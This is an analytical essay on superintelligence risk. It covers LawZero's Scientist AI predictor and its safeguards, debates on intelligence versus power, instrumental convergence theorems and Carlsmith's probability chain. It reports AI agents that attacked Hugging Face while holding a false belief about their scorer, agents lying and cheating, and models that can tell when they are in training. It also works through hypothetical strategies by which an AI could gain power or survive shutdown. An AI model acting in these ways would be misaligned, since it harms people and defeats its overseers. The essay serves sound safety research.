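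In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with flat-Earth pages. An ordinary model trained on it would learn to claim that the Earth is flat, unless its developers later corrected it. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would mainly learn more about the people who write such pages. The researchers hope this will keep the system from adopting human motives as well as human mistakes. A model that learns to continue text as a person would may pick up our desire to survive, but a model that explains why people beg for their lives only has to know that they have this desire.

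This may not work. The system can learn what it looks like for a statement to be true from measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs, but there is much less evidence of this kind about politics or human motives. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assume that the system will apply what it learns to such subjects, and say this assumption needs testing.

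### Keeping goals out of the training

The main safeguard is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never scores the system by what its answers cause to happen. Suppose a patient asks whether a mole is cancerous, and the evidence supports a 30% chance. If developers reward answers that patients rate highly, and patients like good news, training will push the answer below 30%. If developers instead use the log score on old medical records, training will push it towards 30%, because no answer can change how those cases turned out. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames the flattery of today's AI assistants on training them to please people, which makes their reward depend on the effects of what they say.

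The rule also forbids less obvious kinds of feedback. If LawZero released ten versions of the system and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true, it might pick a version whose forecasts helped cause the events they predicted. Developers therefore have to choose between versions using only the fixed training data.

The 2025 plan adds some further safeguards:

- *No memory between questions.* The system starts afresh each time, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next.
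- *Hypothetical questions.* Users can ask how likely something would be if nobody ever acted on the answer. This prevents the system from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts.
- *One correct answer.* The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is 0 ÷ 0, and training can't penalize any answer. A hidden goal could exploit that freedom, so the system should refuse such questions.

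### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany for more researchers and dedicated computing. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the project as "an AI babysitter for other AIs".

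LawZero has so far produced much more theory than working systems. Its July 2026 safety case lists what contextualization must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it. In late November, LawZero's research page presented one experiment and two papers explaining the concept, but no trained Scientist AI.

That experiment used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers blanked out some of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence in a passage. They then asked the model which sentence they had tampered with. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity in this way during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently. This matters for testing AI, but it isn't evidence about whether Scientist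 AI will work.

In early December, LawZero still described Scientist AI as in development. Until a trained system exists, nobody can check how accurate it is or whether it stays free of goals as it becomes more capable.

### Whether goals could appear anyway

A very good predictor has to search for its answers. To predict a chess champion's next move, it must find good moves, and to predict a general's strategy, it must plan a campaign. Training could therefore produce machinery for pursuing goals inside a system that only answers questions. This machinery might come to serve a goal of the system's own. Such a system could answer honestly throughout training, and so get the same score as an honest predictor, then begin to slant its answers later.

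LawZero tries to prevent this by separating searching from judging. In its more recent descriptions, a *generator* proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an *estimator* estimates how likely they are to be true. In Fornasiere and colleagues' account, only the estimator needs to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument from the generator. Similarly, it may take you a while to find the factors of 8,051, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, you can check by multiplying them, without having to trust that person.

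This is a sensible answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that choosing what to think about is a kind of steering. The generator does that steering, and the estimator checks what it produces. But a claim like "this molecule is safe" is much harder to check than a multiplication. To judge it well, the estimator may need to do a difficult search of its own, and then the worry about goals applies to the estimator too.

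Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a hidden goal would also put a theory or network at a disadvantage. They give longer theories a lower starting probability, halving it for each extra bit, so a theory that needed ten extra bits to describe a hidden goal would start 1,024 times less likely. A network that used some of its limited computation for pursuing a hidden goal would have less left for making accurate predictions.

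This is a good argument against a goal that is added to a finished theory. It is weaker if the theory already contains machinery for pursuing goals because that machinery helps with prediction. Adding a goal might then take very few bits, just as it takes only a few words to give a taxi driver a new destination. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

Their 2026 safety case makes the argument more precise by proving that, under certain assumptions:

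chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If we group all possible predictors by how well they score in training, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured any predictor over another. C is the most that training could multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a billion, the upper limit is one in a thousand.

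Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a plot requires the predictor to call 20 dangerous steps safe, and a randomly chosen predictor has a one-in-ten chance of making each mistake. If the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20 would make all of them. But the mistakes might not be independent, because a single false belief about a chemical could lead a predictor to approve every step that uses it.

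They think C is small because training uses no information about what the answers cause, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But if planning machinery improves predictions, training will favour predictors that have it, and we don't know how many of those are dangerous. The theorem doesn't settle this, but it does show what to measure. I think the design makes unwanted goals much less likely than reinforcement learning on long tasks does, because it removes the most obvious reason for them to develop, but this is far from showing that a superhuman predictor would be safe.

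### Acting on the answers

Even if the predictor never develops a goal, its user can use it to pursue her own. She could ask, "What would a skilled fundraiser do next to raise a million dollars?", send the emails it suggests, paste in the replies, and ask again. A short program could do the same thing thousands of times a day, and the predictor and the program together would be an agent.

Bengio and colleagues pointed out this possibility themselves in 2025. They also noted that asking for plans could bring back instrumental convergence. If someone asks which plan is most likely to raise the money, the correct answer might be a plan that stops people from switching off the program. The predictor can give that answer without having goals of its own, but the program may still carry out the plan.

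Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. That would rule out the question about the fundraiser. A second copy of Scientist AI could also check whether answering a question would be likely to cause harm.

LawZero expects people to use its predictor in systems that act. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit would handle the actions, and a guardrail would block any that are too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor forecasts what the patch would do.

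The guardrail in the 2026 safety case compares the odds of harm with and without a proposed output. It takes the natural logarithm of each and blocks the output if the difference is too large. We can apply the same test to the patch. Suppose there is a 1% chance of harm without it:

| Chance of harm with the patch | Difference in log-odds | Decision if the limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.70 | Allow |
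| 20% | 3.21 | Block |

A guardrail like this could prevent many accidents, but it can detect only dangers that can be predicted from its training data. It also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a plan whose dangers the guardrail can't detect. Anyone who controls the whole system can also remove the guardrail. The safety case covers goals that arise inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

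Such an agent would still have one advantage over today's agents, because its goal would be in a question that people could read and its program for taking actions would be ordinary code. Chilson's claim that engineers craft the steering parts of AI agents would be much closer to the truth. People could still choose a terrible goal, but they would at least know what it was.

### Whether anyone would choose to build it

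In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an AI needs a minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one. An agent that works alone will finish in under two hours, but a tool that waits for approval will take more than eighteen. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to Karnofsky, who expected AI to work as a tool because most software does. High-frequency trading programs place orders in microseconds without waiting for a person, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of showing a person how to move.

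Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside tools to use, and can learn to make these choices well. This is a good reason to expect an AI that chooses its own computations and questions to outperform one that doesn't, but it doesn't show that the AI must control anything else. LawZero's generator could make some of these choices too. But companies now teach models to make them largely by rewarding results, and consequence invariance rules out training LawZero's predictor that way.

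In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested instead that superintelligence might come as a large collection of services, each of which does a limited job. To build a bridge, you might use one service to draw up designs, another to test them and a third to estimate the cost. Other services could develop new AI services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do for us, without any single system needing to pursue a long-term goal of its own. Some services might act as agents, but only within a limited task and budget.

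Under Drexler's model, companies could make a lot of money from AI without building the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But the July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this model, because each agent involved also had a limited job. So limiting an AI's task isn't enough if its training has made it willing to go outside the task to succeed.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Branwen's view of what companies would build. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone found a credible way to make them safe, and concludes that the prediction has not come true. In January, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported Bengio's view that most leading AI companies were still pursuing agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs. In September,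 Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described months of incidents in which agents did things that would be crimes if a person did them. Yet the time horizons that METR measures have kept growing, which is hard to explain unless companies are trying to build better agents.

There is still a market for understanding alone. OpenAI's mathematics model did valuable work just by answering questions, and scientists, doctors and investors would pay a lot for accurate probabilities even if they had to make every decision themselves. But a company that can sell both answers and actions has little reason to sell only answers.

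LawZero's predictor may have better prospects as a guardrail. An automatic check that took a few seconds would add only minutes to a job of 100 steps, so a company could make its agents safer without making them much slower. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build a machine that understands without acting, though they would use it to help other machines act.

Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals, and he thought the right response would be security measures to stop them. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to favour more autonomous systems, and they think only global coordination can prevent this. They hope countries will agree on limits more easily if Scientist AI can provide many of the benefits people want from agents.

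## Asking whether skill at steering gives power over the world

Even if companies build AI agents that steer very well, Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that those agents would prevail against people who resist. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks people often confuse intelligence with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

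### Separating skill from resources

Patel's definition of intelligence goes wrong because it measures what people achieve, and a ruler can achieve a great deal just by giving orders. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power has the same problem, because an unintelligent person with the password to a huge bank account scores very well on it.

Yudkowsky suggested on the blog Overcoming Bias that we could roughly measure intelligence by dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted that it was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion calculations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. He fell back on asking which system does better with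 the same resources.

Suppose a ruler and a shopkeeper each try to get a bridge built, and we score the results in bits. If we could put each of them in both positions, we might find this:

| | With a ruler's resources | With a shopkeeper's resources |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| The shopkeeper | 12 bits | 3 bits |

The shopkeeper does better than the ruler in either position, but in real life we see only the ruler's 10 bits and the shopkeeper's 3, so the ruler looks far better at steering. If each had done better than the other in one of the positions, we couldn't rank them. Yudkowsky accepts that some pairs of minds may be like this.

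The result also depends on when we compare people's resources. Stalin was a cobbler's son, and millions of people started life with about as much as he did. Compared with them, he looks either very skilled or very lucky. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site remarks that history happened only once, so we can't learn much from who ended up in charge. For an AI, the relevant resources are the ones it starts with, because we want to know how much more it could get.

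### Whether the most intelligent people have the most power

Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence, as skill with abstract concepts, and points out that physicists don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He thinks people get power mostly by having the authority and trust to make many others collaborate with them, and that games like Go mislead us because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but thinks training it on tasks like coding won't necessarily make it good at getting power.

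Some evidence for this comes from Sweden. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who cite data showing that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, and that people with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this conclusion because chief executives may also need other traits, such as charisma. If few people are both highly intelligent and charismatic, companies will sometimes have to choose a less intelligent candidate who has more charisma.

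In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares count charisma as part of intelligence, since it "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys", so they aren't claiming that nerds run the world. This is a fair answer about a machine better than us at everything, since it would also be better at winning trust. It doesn't answer Patel's point about AI that is brilliant at coding and mediocre at politics.

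A bigger problem for Patel is that human minds differ only slightly compared with how much minds in general could differ. Height may be a poor guide to who scores the most points in a professional basketball league, but nobody in the league is four feet tall. Yudkowsky makes the same point about studies of IQ and income by asking how much you would pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund.

We don't have data on minds far above ours, though, so defenders of the book can't measure how much power such minds would have either. Bostrom has instead used the analogy of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Notes from the Circus objects that this illustrates helplessness without explaining how a machine's accomplishments would become power over people who oppose it. It's reasonable to ask for that explanation because, unlike people building a machine, gorillas didn't make us and never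 had a switch to turn us off.

### Groups of people and groups of copies

Patel thinks intelligence does much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a country's average IQ predicts its prosperity much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. National IQ averages are rough, and richer countries may score higher partly because they have better schools, but the Trevithick example doesn't depend on those averages.

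Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and its copies can share memories. Another imagined an election in which one candidate could talk to every voter individually. In a country with 150 million voters, ten minutes with each would take a human candidate more than 2,800 years without sleep. A hundred thousand copies of an AI could do it in under eleven days.

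Voters might still refuse to trust the AI, however long it talked to them. Copies of an AI also share its mistakes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were nearly all copies of one model, and they kept the same false belief about their scorer. A thousand people with different educations and jobs would have been more likely to include someone who knew it was false.

So the reply weakens Patel's contrast between one AI and a firm, without showing that a group of copies would defeat humanity. Patel's own picture isn't very reassuring, though. If automated firms outcompeted everyone, people would have to rely on owning those firms and on courts that could still make the firms obey their owners.

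### Systems that nobody can predict

In Reason, Chilson argues that some systems are too complex for even a superintelligence to steer. He says that societies, markets and ecosystems are "computationally irreducible", which means that we can only work out what they will do by going through every step. A savings account is different, because we can calculate what it will contain in fifty years without calculating the balance for every day in between.

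Chaos sets a related limit that is easier to quantify. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain that small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast lasts ten days. If a machine measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely, its forecast lasts twenty days, and if it measures them a million times more precisely, thirty. They add that no intelligence could remove all the uncertainty, because some of it comes from the behaviour of atoms.

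Unpredictability rules out some frightening stories. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI kept in a box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could understand, ending in tiny factories that kill everyone. No machine could plan that chain, because too many of its steps would depend on things that nobody can predict.

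But steering doesn't always require long forecasts. In the example above, the error doubles every day, so someone who measures and corrects the system daily never has to deal with more than one day's growth. She can keep the system roughly where she wants it for a month without knowing today what corrections she will have to make by then. AI Impacts says the same about weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, although they would have to keep adjusting.

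AI Impacts also uses the example of pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path after more than a few bounces. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* points out that skilled players avoid the most chaotic situations, and that control usually works this way.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* calls chaotic systems "steerable" because a tiny push can have a huge effect. The reply is that choosing the right push requires knowing the system's precise state, and anyone who knew that could have predicted the system anyway. That seems right for a single tiny push, but someone who can make larger corrections every day needs to know much less.

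Chilson's argument is therefore good against plans that an AI makes once and leaves to unfold, but much weaker against an AI that can keep watching and adjusting its plan. Such an AI would need continuous access to the world, which would give people more chances to notice it and cut it off.

### Markets and institutions that push back

Chilson also says that an AI would have to deal with systems that react to it. He expects markets and societies to constrain the AI through feedback and force it into a game with many players.

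Some of this would certainly happen. A trader who discovers an underpriced share pushes up its price when she buys it, so she can't keep profiting from the same discovery forever. But sellers usually care more about the price than about the buyer. An AI with money could probably buy computers, electricity and people's labour, much as a company does now.

The East India Company shows how far this can go. It was a trading company, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers it had hired. Markets didn't prevent this, and they supplied the soldiers. The British government took over the Company's territories in 1858, but that was little help to Indians who wanted to govern themselves.

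Chilson overstates Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as Pinker did, when he accuses them of assuming that greater intelligence leads to "omnipotent control". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Malo Bourgon of MIRI whether superintelligence would literally give someone the power to control the world. Bourgon said that this depended on the details, but talked about a system as far above us as we are above ants. No ant colony has ever stopped us from building a road, even though we can't predict where an ant will walk and have never kept ants out of all our kitchens.

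### How large an advantage an AI would need

Uncertainty also affects the people trying to stop the AI, and a small advantage over them can be enough if the contest goes on for many rounds. Suppose two card players bet one chip on each hand. Neither can predict the next card, but the better player wins 55% of the hands. She has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 hands and about a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

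She may not be able to. Suppose she starts with only a few chips, her opponent has an unlimited supply, and they play until she goes broke or is so far ahead that she will almost certainly never go broke.

| Hands she wins | Starting chips | Chance that she goes broke |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 67% |
| 55% | 10 | 13% |
| 95% | 2 | 0.3% |

An AI that its developers would switch off after one or two suspicious acts is like a player with two chips. It has more chips if it has copied itself onto computers around the world, or if hospitals and banks can't work without it. Critics who emphasize institutions are right that a modest advantage might not be enough for an AI that starts with very little. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advantage more like the one in the last row, which is so large that starting with little hardly matters.

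### Waiting for experiments

A superintelligence might get a large advantage by inventing new technology. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker argued that such invention would take time no matter how fast the machine could think, because particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world". He concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science as much.

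We can check this with a formula. If f is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and everything else takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ 1,000)

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

A drug that once took four years of thinking and six years of trials would still take six years if the thinking were instant. Pinker is right about any project that depends heavily on experiments.

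Aaronson had already allowed for this. He said his sped-up Einstein could propose experiments to human physicists but would have to wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for the results. He still thought a group of such minds, including sped-up versions of von Neumann and Jane Austen, would quickly become the predominant intellectual force on Earth.

Mateus Araújo, a commenter on their exchange, argued that thinking can sometimes get well ahead of experiments. He said physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862, so a superintelligence could have discovered it 43 years before Einstein did. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave less weight to speed. He imagined a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. If this man thought a thousand times faster, he would probably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis also doubted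 that we can know how much more Einstein would have discovered with extra time.

Some people expect much more from thought alone. A reader of Understanding AI quotes a claim that a superintelligence watching a film of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if this is true, considering a hypothesis is much easier than finding out whether it is correct. Three frames of an apple can't distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, because their predictions at that scale are almost identical.

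Experiments therefore limit how quickly an AI could invent things, although it might shorten the wait by choosing better experiments and running many at once. They matter less to how quickly it could gain power, because money, persuasion and hacking are already ways to get it. Stalin took over the Soviet Union without any new physics.

### Whether an AI would want power

An AI that could take power might still not try. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why it would, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to make that idea precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's situation by the lotteries (outcomes with their probabilities) it can bring about. The agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of them.

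Suppose that an agent cares only about whether an empty lot becomes a park, a school or a supermarket, and that we have no idea which it prefers. We offer it two jobs. In one it can choose the park or the school, and in the other it can choose any of the three. There is a one-in-three chance that the supermarket is its favourite, and then it will take the more powerful job. Otherwise both jobs are equally good, and it tosses a coin. So the chance that it takes the more powerful job is:

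1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

Now suppose the weaker job lets the agent raise the chance of any one use to 50%, and the stronger job lets it raise that chance to 90%. The stronger job is better whatever the agent wants, so the agent will certainly take it. Money, energy and computing power can be useful in roughly this way.

Tarsney gives four definitions of greater power. All of them assume an agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

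| What greater power means | What an agent with unknown goals will do |
|---|---|
| It keeps every lottery it had and gains others | More likely than not, choose greater power |
| It can improve on every lottery it had, whatever it wants | Almost certainly choose greater power |
| Like the first row, but possibly with different outcomes | Be at least as likely to choose greater power as not |
| Like the second row, but possibly with different outcomes | More likely than not, choose greater power |

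Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has warned that results like these can be empty, because if we define power as the ability to pursue your ends without any drawback, then power is obviously useful. Chilson makes a similar complaint about the definition of intelligence. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but not empty, since they also show that an agent may take risks to get power.

We can work out how large a risk the agent should take to get the stronger job. Say it values its favourite use of the lot at 1 and the others at 0, and gets nothing if it tries for the stronger job and fails. If it now has a 50% chance of getting its favourite, it should try as long as the chance of failure is below 44%. If its chance is already 85%, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 6%. So an AI that can get most of what it wants by following the rules has little reason to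 gamble on a takeover.

We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely.

| | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it raises one |
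|---|---|---|
| An agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| An agent that likes only one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

The first agent wants protection from disaster, and the second wants help achieving something unlikely. Tarsney proves that every ranking of all situations by power has this problem. If we know nothing about an AI's goals, we sometimes can't predict which option it will choose.

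The problem largely disappears if an AI has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any goal. If even the strongest AI could never get close to such power, and trying were very risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might be little help in predicting what it would do. The limits that Chilson and Patel describe would then make a takeover less likely to succeed, and an AI that understood this would have less reason to attempt one.

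Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe. He doesn't claim that developers will give AI anything like random goals, and he allows that an AI might be averse to seeking power. He also points out that one agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

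### Thorstad's objections

Tarsney was partly answering Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). As Tarsney presents it, Thorstad examined formal arguments from reinforcement learning research and found that they neither show what they are supposed to nor strongly support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof, and notes that the earlier theorems rely on specific assumptions about an agent's goals and surroundings. He also stresses that Thorstad found a lack of support for power-seeking but didn't claim to prove that AI won't seek power.

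Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal realization*: power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: many agents would seek power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: many agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people would want to rule the world. He thinks the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, while most of the arguments support only the first.

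Tarsney's results go somewhat beyond the first claim, because they concern what agents would choose. But they take the agent's values as given, and someone who hates robbing banks may already count a robbery as a terrible outcome, however useful the money would be.

Thorstad's main example of a weak argument is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, the theorem is that most possible goals favour keeping options open, and so not being shut down. For example, if an agent can end up in one of four states, only one of which is being switched off, and each state is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 75% chance that it will prefer to stay on.

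Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters. Suppose there are twelve of these states, and in each the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. Twelve of the sixteen states are now in Dreamland, so the same reasoning gives a 75% chance that the agent will go there and count sheep forever. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that these states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

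This is a strong objection to counting states. Thorstad adds that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his upbringing influenced his values. An AI's values will likewise depend on how developers train it, and the theorem doesn't account for training.

Thorstad is more hopeful about training than the evidence from 2026 justifies. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It answered no, for the right moral reasons. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could also give moral reasons, and they carried on anyway. A correct answer about an imaginary case shows that a model understands morality, but we also need to know what it does when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

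Aaronson suggests that things could also go wrong with an AI that has no interest in ruling anyone. He says humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, more often because the animals were in the way or people didn't care enough to protect them than because of any desire to dominate them. Thorstad could accept this and reply that nobody has shown that an AI would care as little about us.

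## Working out what the definition changes in risk estimates and rules

Anyone who assigns a probability to each step from capable AI to catastrophe can work out how much of the total depends on the definition of intelligence. Carlsmith (2021) assigned such probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and treated steering as a separate requirement.

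By "intelligence" Carlsmith means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He says he doesn't mean anything broader, like "optimization power" or "achieving objectives". His argument is about AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
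- *Agentic planning*: they make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining power over people.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, for example, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan isn't necessarily an agentic planner, because it may not have chosen its words to advance any objective. But a system that only answers questions would be an agentic planner if it chose its answers that way.

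Carlsmith then gives six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
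| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are too old to use as a forecast, but they are still useful for seeing how a definition changes a risk estimate.

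### Changing one number

The definition matters most for Carlsmith's 80% estimate about incentives, a word he uses broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables. Similarly, companies might build agents because agents are useful, because training an agent is the cheapest way to get some other ability, or because planning develops in a sophisticated system whether or not anyone wanted it.

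The remaining 20% is mostly the possibility that specialised systems without these properties will do the work instead. Carlsmith takes this seriously because people have often been wrong about which abilities a task needs. For example, someone might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but he thought the cars of 2021 managed with very little.

| Chance of strong incentives to build agents | Overall risk |
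|---|---|
| 20%, for a sceptic who expects companies to build mostly tools | 1.3% |
| 80%, Carlsmith's figure | 5.1% |
| 100%, if every very capable system counts as an agent | 6.4% |

The 6.4% is misleading if it comes only from a definition. Suppose we call every very capable system an agent. Companies certainly have strong incentives to build very capable systems, so the 80% becomes 100%. But our "agents" now include systems without objectives, and Carlsmith's later probabilities weren't about those.

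Those later probabilities multiply to 9.9%. If that figure applies to 80% of the cases we now call agents, and the risk in the other 20% is zero, the average is 7.9%. The new definition therefore raises the second probability from 80% to 100% but lowers the product of the later ones from 9.9% to 7.9%, so the overall risk is still 0.65 × 1.00 × 0.079 = 0.051, or 5.1%.

To get to 6.4%, someone has to believe that very capable systems really will make plans and understand power. They might have good evidence for this, since companies now compete to build agents that can finish longer and longer tasks. Anyone redoing the calculation in December 2026 could therefore reasonably raise the 80% to nearly 100%, whichever definition they use.

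Even then, the overall risk would rise by only about a quarter. Changing the 80% alone could not have taken Carlsmith's estimate past 10%. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, so the fairest comparison sets both the 65% for feasibility and the 80% for incentives to 100%. This gives 9.9%, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that catastrophe is nearly certain. Part of the gap is because Carlsmith's argument also covers machines much weaker than a superintelligence. Most of the rest must come from their views on how hard it is to build AI that won't seek power, and on whether people could stop AI that does.

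### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Carlsmith warns that long chains of probabilities can mislead. People are often reluctant to call anything 99% likely. If six steps each deserve 99%, the product is 94%, but someone who gives each step only 90% will get 53%.

It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored several warnings. That should lower our estimate of their chances of containing it, but we may still be picturing the more competent people we imagined at the start.

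A catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps didn't. For example, somebody might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower limit and would add a percentage point or two. The sceptic's 1.3% is also too low, because it assumes no risk in the 80% of cases where incentives are weak.

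As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%. It leaves out the step about incentives and allows for weak incentives within the 35%. The product is 4.6%, so listing agency separately doesn't seem to keep his estimate low. This is a weak check, though, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that we should ask how likely we are to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how likely we are to avoid catastrophe. Soares also objects to the framing, saying it may be more natural to think of many separate ways to fail.

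Suppose safety requires six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones do. The chance that all six go right is 26%, so the risk is 74%. People who favor moderate probabilities will therefore get a low risk from a list of things that must go wrong and a high risk from a list of things that must go right. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for his six steps gave a total risk of about 1% to about 40%.

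### Which step a rule would change

Carlsmith's steps also help compare rules. A limit on computing power would make dangerous agents harder to build, which would lower the 65% for feasibility. Making companies pay for the harm that agents do would lower the 80% for incentives. Safety tests could stop companies from releasing the agents that would do the trillion dollars of damage.

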